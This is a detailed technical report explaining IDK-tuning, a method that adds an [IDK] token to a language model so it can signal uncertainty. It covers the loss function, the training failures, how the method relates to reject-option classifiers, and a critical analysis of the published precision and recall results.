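# The [IDK] token: teaching a language model to signal "I don't know"

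## What the [IDK] token is and the problem it addresses

The [IDK] token is an entry that researchers add to a language model's vocabulary to stand for "I don't know". A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. With the extra entry, it can output [IDK] where it would probably have produced a wrong word, and the reader can treat the answer as missing instead of believing a false one. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues introduced the token and IDK-tuning, a method for training existing models to use it, in *I Don't Know*, which they presented in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

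### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer ones. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can output, typically tens of thousands. For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A program then picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this process formally, with the model producing a new probability distribution over the vocabulary at every step.

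The probabilities come from training on large amounts of existing text, a stage known as pretraining. Take the sentence opening that Cohen and colleagues use as their example, "Paris is the capital of". The training text continues with "France", which makes "France" the gold token, the one that actually comes next. Suppose that a weak model produces the following probabilities (the numbers are invented for illustration):

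| Next token | Model's probability | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.20 | 1 |
| Germany | 0.50 | 0 |
| All other tokens together | 0.30 | 0 |

The right-hand column is a one-hot target, which puts all of the probability on the gold token. The training loss, cross-entropy, measures how far the model's column is from the target column. With a one-hot target, it reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the gold token. Here that is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the model had put 0.90 on "France", the loss would have been about 0.11. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of "France" and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, because the probabilities must sum to one.

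The loss depends only on the gold token's probability, so putting 0.50 on "Germany" raises the loss no more than spreading the same 0.50 over a thousand unrelated words. The target also never includes an option for "none of these".

### Fluent falsehoods

Because the probabilities always sum to one, some token always ranks highest, even if only by a small margin. The model can write "I don't know" with ordinary tokens, but a model trained only on text gives those words a high probability only where similar text would contain them. A biographical sentence that begins "She was born on" continues with a date, so the model supplies a grammatical, correctly formatted date whether or not its training data contained the right one. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

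For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if the model had one. In three attempts it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Errors in the training text explain some hallucinations, but not all of them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining pushes models towards hallucination even when every sentence in the training data is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model without enough evidence for a particular date can only guess. In their simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the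 model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Current models therefore hardly need an [IDK] token to complete "Paris is the capital of", though the sentence is a handy illustration. They need the token for birthdays and other obscure details.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models hallucinate because they are trained to match the distribution of text, not because they generate it word by word. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of how people write. In 2026 they concluded that adding more expressions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough. A model can avoid these errors only by departing from the frequencies in its training data, for instance by declining to answer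 far more often than the text does. IDK-tuning is one way to force such a departure, because it changes the training target.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Minimising cross-entropy tends to produce calibration, and pretrained models are often calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

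Calibration does not make a model truthful. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it produced would be wrong 364 times out of 365. A reader who sees only the chosen date doesn't learn how low its probability was.

Abstention, or declining to answer, makes that hidden number visible in the model's behaviour. A model that abstains gives up some answers that would have been right. The usual measure of how much it still attempts is coverage, the share of questions it answers. Common benchmarks make the loss from abstaining look larger than it is, because most of them score an abstention the same as an error. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini made far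 fewer errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 article that this kind of scoring is a main reason hallucination persists in current models despite many techniques that reduce it.

### Why a low probability is hard to read

One way to make an ordinary language model abstain is to discard any answer whose top probability falls below a threshold. This works less well in running text, where a low top probability doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates this with Vänern, a lake in Sweden. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one right continuation, so a spread-out distribution means that the model lacks the fact. After "Vänern is", there are many good continuations, so even a perfect model would produce a spread-out distribution.

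Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the thing being predicted. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a fair coin toss, where no amount of training data can make a forecast of heads more than 50% certain.

A token that means "I don't know" should respond to uncertainty about a fact, not to uncertainty about which of several suitable wordings comes next. There is some evidence that a network holds the information needed to tell these apart. Ahdritz and colleagues ran a small and a large model over the same text and looked at the tokens on which the small model was uncertain. Where the large model was confident, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to a gap in knowledge; where both were uncertain, they attributed it to the text. They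 then trained a linear classifier on the small model's internal activations to predict which case applied, without access to the large model. It scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on code. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it left out borderline tokens, on which the large model was neither clearly confident nor clearly uncertain. The labels are also less accurate because the large model has knowledge gaps of its own.

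During training, IDK-tuning treats any top prediction that differs from the gold token as a mistake, even when the predicted word would also have fit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be ill-posed for some tokens, and suggest restricting it to names and similar items in future work.

### From the reject option to a vocabulary entry

The idea of giving a machine an explicit way to decline is much older than language models. In a 1957 paper in the *IRE Transactions on Electronic Computers*, Chow designed a system for recognising printed characters, with one channel for each character and another for rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the version based on penalties, now known as the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *d*. If the best answer is right with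 probability *p*, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so abstaining has the lower average penalty whenever *p* is below 1 − *d*.

That rule only requires a threshold on the finished classifier's output, with no special training. In 2019, two groups instead trained neural networks to abstain by adding one class to the network's existing ones.

In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) let a network reduce its classification loss by putting probability on an extra class for abstaining, but penalized it for doing so. The network never abstains if the penalty is very high, and can abstain on everything if it is close to zero. In one experiment, they smudged a tenth of the training images and gave those images random labels. At its best point in training, the network abstained on almost exactly the smudged images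 in the test set, though nobody had labelled any images for abstention.

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats the decision to abstain as part of betting on a horse race. The network splits its money among the *m* real classes and an (*m*+1)-th option, which is to keep the money. A winning bet pays *o* times the stake, while money held back keeps its value. The best strategy is never to bet if *o* is below 1 and always to bet everything if *o* is above *m*, so abstention is useful only when *o* is between 1 and *m*.

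The closest forerunner of the [IDK] objective came a year later. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) divides the training target between the true label and the abstention class according to the network's own running predictions. When those predictions put little probability on the true label, most of the target goes to abstention. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier's error rate fell from 6.05% when it answered every image to 1.93% when it answered 90% of them. At the same coverage, Deep Gamblers reached 2.19% and a plain threshold on the top probability reached 2.89%. Most of the improvement therefore came from skipping hard images, which a threshold also does, and the extra class added a smaller amount. A fair test of the [IDK] token has to include a comparison with a threshold.

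These classifiers could be trained without marking examples "abstain" by hand, a process that *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) describes as slow and often not useful. They still needed a correct class label for every image, whereas a language model needs no separate labels because the next token of any text serves as the label.

An image classifier chooses once per picture from perhaps ten or a hundred classes, one of which is right, whereas a language model chooses at every token from tens of thousands of candidates, several of which may be acceptable. The language model's output also becomes part of its next input, so an [IDK] can appear in the middle of a sentence that still has to continue, which makes longer texts difficult. But abstention needs no separate machinery, because [IDK] is in the same probability distribution as "France" and "Germany" and the usual decoding program can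 select it.

### The 2024 proposal

Roi Cohen, Konstantin Dobler and Gerard de Melo work at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, Germany, and their co-author Eden Biran is at Tel Aviv University. They place their method among those for calibration and for selective prediction in language tasks, and do not cite Chow or the classifiers with an abstention class.

IDK-tuning adds [IDK] to the vocabulary of an already trained model, the base model, and continues training it on ordinary text. At each position, the model's most probable token is compared with the gold token, the one that actually comes next in the text. If they match, training proceeds as usual, with a small penalty for any probability on [IDK]. If they differ, part of the target probability moves from the gold token to [IDK], and that part grows as the gold token's probability falls further below that of the model's top token.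 In the main experiments the gold token always keeps at least half of the target, so the model still learns to predict the right token while learning to signal when it would have missed it.

The method differs from earlier work on language models partly in when it intervenes. Cohen and colleagues apply it during continued pretraining, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task, and expect later fine-tuning to build on a model that can already express uncertainty. They started from an existing model because training from scratch would have cost too much, and because the method uses the rough calibration such a model already has. Even so, they list the expense of continued pretraining as a limitation, since many academic laboratories could not afford it for a large model.

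The other choice is to train on unlabelled text alone. Several earlier methods trained models on statements already marked true or false. IDK-tuning instead relies on the hypothesis that a signal learned from mistakes in ordinary next-token prediction will carry over to factual questions.

Cohen and Dobler explained their motives in *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, an interview on the Hasso Plattner Institute's website. Cohen complained that current models "always answer", even without the underlying knowledge, so users have to wonder each time whether an answer is invented. Dobler worried that people take such answers at face value, but added that a model that always returned "I don't know" would make no errors and be of little use. Both see the token as a step towards something more helpful than declining to answer, because once a model has signalled uncertainty, a system could use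 more computing time on the question or fetch relevant text from another source.

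## How training moves probability to the [IDK] token

Following the IDK-tuning loss through one training step and then averaging it over many steps helps show when a model will learn to output [IDK].

### One training step

At every position in the text, the training program takes the probability of the gold token and the highest probability of any token, and computes the Uncertainty Factor:

λ = Π × (1 − p(gold) / max p)

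The cap, Π, is a constant between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues set it to 1/2 without tuning. If the gold token is the model's top prediction, the fraction equals 1 and λ is 0. As the gold token's probability falls relative to the top prediction's, λ approaches Π.

When λ is above 0, the program uses a mixed target, with 1 − λ on the gold token and λ on [IDK]. The cross-entropy against that target is:

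L(IDK) = −(1 − λ) ln p(gold) − λ ln p([IDK])

Suppose the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at probability 0.60 and "France" at 0.30. Then λ = 1/2 × (1 − 0.30/0.60) = 0.25, so the target probability is 0.75 for "France" and 0.25 for [IDK]. The table compares this with ordinary training, assuming that [IDK] starts at 0.01. The "push" is the target probability minus the model's probability. If λ is treated as a constant, the push gives the direction and strength with which training changes a token's score.

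| Token | Model's probability | Ordinary target | Ordinary push | IDK-tuning target | IDK-tuning push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| France | 0.30 | 1 | +0.70 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| [IDK] | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.25 | +0.24 |
| All others | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |

Ordinary training and IDK-tuning push down the wrong answer, "Germany", equally fast. But IDK-tuning raises [IDK] as well as "France", so the model learns a little less about the right answer from each mistake.

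If "France" had been the top prediction, λ would be 0. The program would then use ordinary cross-entropy and add the false-positive penalty:

L(FP) = −ln(1 − p([IDK]))

The penalty is about 0.01 when [IDK] has a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy already lowers the probability of [IDK] at these positions, because every token except the gold one has a target of 0. The penalty doubles that downward push. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method, SEAL, that includes a term with the same purpose. *PRISM* (2026) describes that term as discouraging abstention where a correct prediction is feasible.

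Each position therefore gets one of two losses: cross-entropy plus the penalty if λ is 0, and L(IDK) without the penalty otherwise.

### How [IDK] can win

Cohen and colleagues write that capping [IDK]'s share of the target probability at 1/2 prevents it from ever becoming a better prediction than the gold token. This holds for any single target, because the gold token always keeps at least half. But the model predicts before the gold token is known, so it learns to match the average target across many similar contexts. [IDK] can have a higher probability in that average than any one gold token, because the gold token varies between contexts and [IDK] doesn't.

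The following calculation is this report's, not the paper's. Suppose that, over many similar contexts, the next token follows the model's own probabilities, with one token at 0.1 and ninety tokens at 0.01 each. In a tenth of cases, the leading token is right and λ is 0. In the rest, λ = 1/2 × (1 − 0.01/0.1) = 0.45. If we hold λ fixed and leave out the penalty, the average target is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 for [IDK], 0.1 for the leading token and 0.0055 for each of the others, which makes [IDK] the most probable token by a wide margin.

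The table gives the same calculation for other distributions. The last column shows the probability of [IDK] that would minimise the average loss with the penalty included.

| Model's probabilities | Leading token, average target | [IDK], average target | [IDK] with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| One at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.16 |
| One at 0.1, ninety at 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.37 |
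| Two at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty nearly halves the probability of [IDK] where the model is usually right, but lowers it by only about a tenth where the model is mostly guessing.

The general formula for the third column is Π × (1 − S/m), where m is the highest probability and S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. When there are many alternatives, each with a tiny probability, this is close to Π × (1 − m). With a cap of Π = 1/2, [IDK] becomes more probable than the leading token when m is below about one third, or about 0.26 with the penalty. Raising the cap makes the model abstain at higher levels of confidence, as lowering the abstention penalty does in Chow's rule.

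IDK-tuning can also correct overconfidence, which a plain threshold on the top probability can't do. Suppose that in a certain kind of context a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 but is right only half the time, and that the gold token has 0.01 when the model is wrong. Because λ is positive whenever the model is wrong, the average target for [IDK] is about 0.25, compared with 0.05 if the model were right 90% of the time. The model has to recognise such contexts to benefit. In the interview with the Hasso Plattner Institute, Cohen said that the model must learn to represent internally how certain its answers are, and that this representation also applies to content outside the training data.

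Freedom of wording raises [IDK] too: ninety acceptable ways to continue "Vänern is" have the same effect as ninety guesses at an obscure name.

### Weak points in the printed formula

λ measures how far the gold token's probability is below that of the most probable token. Cohen and colleagues describe it as larger the more uncertain the model is, but it can be very small when the model is very uncertain. If "Germany" has probability 0.50 and "France" has 0.49, λ is only 0.01 when "France" is right and 0 when "Germany" is. The model is wrong about half the time but gets almost no training signal to abstain. If "Germany" still had 0.50 but the rest were spread evenly over fifty tokens, the average target for [IDK] would be 0.245.

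An even spread over many answers has the same effect. A model that gave each of 365 birthdays an equal probability would have a λ of 0 for all of them, even though it had no information about the date. Real predictions are rarely that even, but the more evenly a model divides its probability among the plausible dates, the less it learns to predict [IDK]. This is a weakness because the method is most useful for facts like birthdays.

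The other difficulty is whether the maximum includes [IDK]. The paper defines it as the highest probability on "any token" and doesn't exclude [IDK]. Suppose that [IDK] has 0.5, "France" 0.3 and "Germany" 0.2, and that "France" is right. If the maximum covers only ordinary tokens, "France" has the highest probability, so λ is 0, the penalty applies, and the combined downward push on [IDK] is 1.0. If the maximum includes [IDK], then λ = 1/2 × (1 − 0.3/0.5) = 0.2, the penalty doesn't apply, and the push is only 0.3. Under this reading, every gold token has a positive λ whenever [IDK] has the highest probability, so the penalty doesn't apply in the contexts where the model overuses [IDK].

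In the example with one token at 0.1 and ninety at 0.01, recomputing λ as the probabilities change brings [IDK] to about 0.49 and the best ordinary token to about 0.06 if the maximum includes [IDK]. If the maximum excludes it, the values are about 0.39 and 0.11. The paper does not specify which version produced the published models, and only the released code could show this.

### The training run

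The largest model that Cohen and colleagues tuned was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on random samples from a version of The Pile, a large public collection of text, with a set of copyrighted books removed. The run took 1,024 steps, each using 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 1 billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose to 4 × 10⁻⁵ over the first tenth of the run, then fell gradually to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

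Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Cohen and colleagues gave [IDK] a random embedding and trained it along with all the model's other parameters.

The researchers used the same settings for Pythia, a family of research models, in sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models accept only 2,048 tokens at a time, so each training step covered half as much text. For BERT, an older model that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it, they hid one token in each input and applied the loss to that token.

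The loss adds little computation to a training step, because λ is calculated from probabilities the model has already computed. Most of the computation goes into continuing to train the whole model. Cohen and colleagues used Nvidia H100 or A100 processors for Mistral-7B, one to four A6000s for Pythia and a single A100 for BERT, but did not report how many hours the runs took. The large runs required too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so the paper has no error bars or other estimate of how much the results would vary between runs.

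### What each part of the loss contributes

Cohen and colleagues trained further versions of Mistral-7B with parts of the loss changed or removed, and tested them on factual sentence completion. They used two measures, both of which compare the tuned model with the base model:

- **IDK recall** is the share of questions the base model got wrong on which the tuned model predicts [IDK].
- **IDK error rate** is the share of questions the base model got right on which the tuned model predicts [IDK].

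For example, suppose the base model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the tuned model predicts [IDK] on 300 of the 500 questions the base model got wrong and 50 of the 500 it got right, its IDK recall is 60% and its IDK error rate is 10%. IDK recall differs from ordinary recall, which counts correct answers.

Raising the cap increased IDK recall but also slightly raised the IDK error rate. This fits the calculation above, in which a higher Π lets [IDK] overtake answers the model is more confident in. The IDK error rate rose less when the loss included both the adaptive λ and the penalty.

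To test the adaptive λ, Cohen and colleagues replaced it with a fixed one equal to Π. The adaptive version gave a lower IDK error rate with little loss of IDK recall. If the fixed λ applied only to mistakes, the two versions would differ most when the right answer was a close second. With two answers at 0.5 each, a fixed λ of 1/2 would give [IDK] an average target of 0.25, while the adaptive λ gives it none. So although ignoring near-ties has a drawback, it also makes the model less likely to abandon an answer that has a good chance of being right.

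Adding the penalty also lowered the IDK error rate without a significant drop in IDK recall.

The paper reports these comparisons only as plotted points, and it tested fewer values of Π with the adaptive λ than with the fixed one because computing power was limited. The overall trends are plausible and agree with how the loss works, but small differences between neighbouring settings are weak evidence without repeated runs.

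### Two kinds of collapse

When Cohen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with L(IDK), without the cap or the penalty, training collapsed and the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

With no cap, which is the same as setting Π to 1, the printed formula lets a model reach almost the lowest possible loss without predicting any text. If the model gives [IDK] a probability close to 1 at every position, the ratio of the gold token's probability to the maximum probability is close to 0, so λ is close to 1. Almost the whole target then falls on [IDK], and the loss approaches its minimum of zero. A cap of 1/2 prevents this by keeping at least half of the target on the gold token, so the loss becomes very large if the model gives that token a probability near 0.

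The loophole exists only if the maximum includes [IDK]. Otherwise, λ would still be 0 whenever the most probable ordinary token was correct, and giving that token almost no probability would produce a large loss. The collapse is therefore some evidence that the experiments used the formula as printed.

*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards against this collapse as heuristics. Its own method avoids the problem because a "don't know" output only postpones the answer, which the model must give at the final step.

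Most of Cohen and colleagues' runs were stable with the cap at 1/2 and the penalty. The ordinary cross-entropy rose slightly at the start and in almost all cases soon returned to its earlier level.

The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, failed in a different way even with both safeguards. Their cross-entropy rose sharply, and they drifted towards giving every token about the same probability. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got every prediction wrong. Both models recovered somewhat by the end of training but remained well below their original quality.

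Cohen and colleagues traced this failure to the token's starting probability. In both models it was so small that it was rounded to zero, even in the 32-bit format they had chosen for its greater precision. The logarithm in L(IDK) then made the loss very large, which led to very large gradients, and gradients determine each parameter update. In the 410-million-parameter model, the probability of [IDK] also started below 5 × 10⁻⁹, but this was large enough to keep training stable.

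This explanation may be incomplete. If λ is treated as a constant, the gradient that raises the score of [IDK] never exceeds 0.5, however large the loss becomes. The gradients could become very large if training also backpropagated through λ. The paper does not specify whether it did. If so, the model could reduce its loss by making λ smaller, and λ is 0 when all tokens are equally probable. That would explain the drift towards uniform predictions, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it.

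### Giving the token a better start

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a different initial embedding, or a small bias towards [IDK] early in training, might prevent the failure in small models. They leave this for future work.

Galashov and colleagues faced a similar problem, since their pretrained models had not been trained to output "don't know". They used a spare vocabulary entry for it and added a constant to every token's score, chosen so that a model that otherwise scored all tokens equally would start with a probability of 0.9 on "don't know". Training went better when this starting probability was 0.9 or higher.

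In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that adjustment multiplies the odds of "don't know" by about 900,000. A token that would otherwise start with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ would start at about 0.0045, which is still low but far too large to be rounded to zero.

IDK-tuning probably could not start [IDK] at a probability as high as 0.9. [IDK] would be the most probable token at every position from the first step. If the maximum probability is taken over all tokens, including [IDK], the false-positive penalty would not apply at any position until an ordinary token became more probable than [IDK].

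## Effects on factual precision, recall and retained knowledge

Cohen and colleagues tested their models mainly on short factual questions whose answers a program can check. IDK-tuned Mistral-7B gave far fewer wrong answers than the base model on all five datasets. It also gave fewer right answers on four of them, including one where the number of right answers fell by about two fifths.

### The tests

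The facts came from three collections. LAMA consists of sentences with a missing fact, grouped by source into Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and PopQA asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The models had to answer from memory, without supporting text or a list of options.

The researchers had GPT-4 turn each TriviaQA and PopQA question into the opening of a sentence, using a prompt they checked by hand on 45 questions. An example in the prompt turns "Where was Michael Jackson born?" into "Michael Jackson was born in". This format suits the [IDK] token because the answer begins at the next token, as in training. But it makes some questions ambiguous. "Michael Jackson was born in" can truthfully continue with "1958", which would count as wrong because the question asked for a place. A model that abstained there would improve its precision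 without avoiding a falsehood. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Any output other than [IDK] counts as an attempt. Precision is the share of attempts that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The base model attempts everything, so its precision and recall both equal its accuracy. The published figures also let us calculate coverage (recall divided by precision) and the share of questions answered wrongly (coverage minus recall).

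| Dataset | Base accuracy (%) | Precision after tuning (%) | Recall after tuning (%) | Coverage after tuning (%) | Wrong answers before (% of questions) | Wrong answers after (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 16.5 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 88.5 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 71.7 | 48.0 | 19.7 |
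| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 64.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 50.5 | 76.4 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 49.5 | 13.5 |

On 1,000 PopQA questions, the base model would give 355 right answers and 645 wrong ones. The tuned model would answer about 262, with 205 right and 57 wrong. It would lose 150 right answers and avoid 588 wrong ones, or about four wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost.

### Is the loss of recall small?

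Average recall across the five datasets fell from 50.5 to 44.6, but the loss varied widely. Recall didn't change on TriviaQA, and it fell by 3% of its original value on SQuAD, 8% on T-REx, 16% on Google-RE and 42% on PopQA. The paper's abstract describes "only a small loss of encoded knowledge", which is fair for TriviaQA and SQuAD but hard to justify for PopQA.

The large drop on PopQA fits the loss function, because the base model answers many questions about obscure subjects correctly but with low confidence. On balance, the base model would have correctly answered about a fifth of the PopQA questions on which the tuned model abstained.

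The TriviaQA result is more surprising because the tuned model abstained on 28% of the questions and still gave as many right answers as the base model. The published totals don't show whether nearly all of its abstentions fell on questions the base model got wrong, or whether it lost some right answers and gained others.

Cohen and colleagues summarise the balance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Average F1 rose from 50.5 to 55.0, but on PopQA it fell from 35.5 to 32.5, below the score of the untouched base model. F1 is a poor guide to whether an abstention was worthwhile. Written in terms of coverage, it is:

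F1 = 2 × (share of questions answered correctly) / (1 + coverage)

Dropping a group of answers raises F1 only if the fraction of them that are correct is below half the current F1. For the base model on PopQA, that threshold is about 18%. About 20% of the answers the tuned model dropped were correct, so its F1 fell, even though most readers would prefer no answer to one with an 80% chance of being wrong.

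### Comparison with other ways to abstain

The paper compares IDK-tuning with three methods that leave the base model unchanged:

- **Confidence threshold.** The model abstains if the probability of the first token of its answer is below a fixed value, which the researchers chose on a separate set of questions.
- **P(True).** The model completes the sentence, and a second prompt asks it whether the result is true. Any reply other than "true" counts as an abstention.
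- **Semantic entropy.** The model writes several completions, and a second program groups them by meaning. If more than half fall into one group, a random member of that group becomes the answer. Otherwise the model abstains.

The averages below cover the same five datasets. The last row shows a control model, which Cohen and colleagues trained on exactly the same text as the IDK-tuned model but with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

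| Method | Average precision (%) | Average recall (%) | Average F1 | Wrong answers on PopQA (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 64.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 68.0 | 39.7 | 49.2 | 11.3 |
| P(True) | 56.4 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 43.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.1 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 9.3 |
| IDK-tuning | 76.4 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 5.7 |
| Control on the same text | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 64.8 |

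The control's average accuracy barely differed from the base model's. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the [IDK]-trained model learned new facts from another billion tokens of text.

Experiments with abstaining classifiers showed that a plain threshold works well on images, so a threshold on the probability of the first answer token is the most important of the three alternatives to IDK-tuning. On PopQA, the threshold and IDK-tuning had almost the same recall, 20.6% and 20.5%, but the threshold left about twice as many wrong answers. On Google-RE and T-REx, IDK-tuning had higher recall and precision than the threshold. These results are good evidence that the [IDK] token carries information that the probability of the first answer token lacks.

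The threshold could have been stronger, though, because the probability of a first token such as "New" reveals little about whether the model will finish with "New York" or "New Delhi". The choice of threshold is also puzzling. With a threshold of zero, the model would never abstain and would match the base model's F1, yet the chosen thresholds gave a lower F1 on all five datasets. The researchers must have optimised something other than F1, or the thresholds transferred badly to the test questions.

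P(True) probably performed worse than it could have because it relies on an instruction to reply only "true" or "false", and Mistral-7B-v0.1 had not been trained to follow instructions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), which presents a later method for fine-tuning models to express ignorance, avoids a similar problem by showing the pretrained model three worked examples before each question.

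Semantic entropy came closest to IDK-tuning. The two methods had nearly equal recall on four datasets, so their precision is easy to compare. IDK-tuning's precision was higher by only 0.5 points on T-REx and 1.8 on SQuAD, but by 4.0 on TriviaQA and 9.4 on PopQA. The average F1 scores, 55.0 and 54.1, are too close to show which method is better overall. Ordinary continued training should have changed little, but it moved the control's accuracy on SQuAD by 2.2 points.

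The methods also differ in when they need extra compute. Semantic entropy needs no training, but it has to generate several completions for every question and group them. IDK-tuning needs a large training run, after which each question takes a single pass. A developer with few questions to answer would probably prefer semantic entropy, and one with millions might prefer IDK-tuning.

### How firm the numbers are

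Cohen and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, a second training run would be costly and testing by prompting involves no randomness. The second reason doesn't apply to semantic entropy, which samples its completions. Testing on a limited set of questions also adds uncertainty, which they could have estimated by resampling the questions, without retraining the model.

The comparison also shows each method at only one balance between precision and coverage. A curve showing how precision changes as a model answers more or fewer questions would allow comparisons at equal coverage. The researchers could have drawn one for the tuned model by varying the [IDK] probability above which it abstains. They varied the cap Π instead, which required a new training run for each point.

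*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines questions that instruction-tuned models answer with high confidence. On 5,537 such questions, Mistral-7B was right 74.6% of the time. Discarding the 20% of answers with the lowest token confidence raised accuracy to 77.5%, and discarding 30% raised it to 78.8%. The paper attributes the small gains to instruction tuning, which makes models almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Confidence thresholds may therefore work worse on chat models than they did on the base model in the IDK experiments. These experiments don't show whether the [IDK] token keeps its advantage after instruction tuning.

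No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Mistral-7B experiment. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* discusses IDK-tuning but does not rerun it. The closest test comes from SEAL, which applies nearly the same loss during fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. On 500 PopQA questions, Huang and colleagues found that SEAL's rejection token was among the model's top three predictions for 77.8% of unfamiliar questions and had a probability below 0.1 for 75.2% of familiar ones. These results support the idea behind the loss but don't confirm the precision and recall figures for IDK-tuning.

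### Other models and question types

BERT answered far fewer questions correctly than Mistral-7B before tuning and abstained far more often afterward. On the SQuAD part of LAMA, its accuracy before tuning was 9.5%. After tuning, its precision was 80.2% and its recall 6.4%, so it answered about 8% of the questions. On Google-RE, precision rose from 23.0% to 78.1% while recall fell to 15.9%. Cohen and colleagues describe BERT's loss of recall as small, which is true in percentage points, but BERT lost about a third of its correct answers on these two datasets and 11% on T-REx.

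BERT also allows a comparison with the threshold at almost equal precision. On T-REx, the two methods had precision of 72.5% and 71.5%, but IDK-tuning had a recall of 53.0%, against 35.9% for the threshold.

Before tuning, Mistral-7B averaged 28.2% accuracy on six standard multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion. After tuning, its precision was 48.8% and its recall 20.8%, so it answered roughly 43% of the questions and gave about a quarter fewer right answers. The threshold did somewhat worse, with 45.0% precision and 18.5% recall.

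Cohen and colleagues take the smaller gain in precision as a sign that the model is more certain about multiple-choice questions. However, it answered a smaller share of them than of the sentence completions, and about half of its answers were wrong. A bigger concern is that the base model scored only 28.2% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little knowledge for abstention to preserve. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that do well on such tests.

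Across Mistral-7B and Pythia models of different sizes, recall and F1 after tuning rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, while precision rose only slightly. The two smallest models lost most of their recall because their training had collapsed. Among the rest, some of the upward trend would appear without IDK-tuning, because larger base models know more facts. The share of original right answers that each model keeps would better show whether size helps the method. Mistral-7B also comes from a different family, so size isn't the only difference between it and the Pythia models.

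### Withheld answers and lost knowledge

Recall can fall because the model outputs [IDK] where it would otherwise have answered correctly, or because the extra training has damaged its knowledge. In the first case, a developer could recover the answer by blocking the [IDK] token.

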